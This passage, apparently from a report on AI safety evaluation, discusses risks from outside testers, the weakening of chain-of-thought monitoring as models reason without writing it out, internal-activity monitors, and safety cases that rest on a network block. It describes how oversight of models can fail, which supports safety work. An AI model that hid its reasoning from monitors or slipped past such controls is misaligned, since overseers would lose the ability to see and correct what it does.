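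Outside testers can also introduce risks. Irregular, an outside partner, built the environments where the incidents happened. A developer that gives more organisations access to models without safeguards gets more opinions but also has more test environments to secure.

Assessors and developers both need to know what a model is doing, and this may be getting harder. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has turned towards safety work that brings practical benefits sooner. One reason is concern that people will catch fewer problems by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

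The team is therefore developing monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Anthropic already uses some of these tools in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. A safety case could include them as an extra safeguard, as long as its main claim would still hold if they missed something. For a model under test, the main claim could rest on a network block, which engineers can check before each run. After release, the developer cannot rely on the same block, because most customers want a model that can act on real systems.
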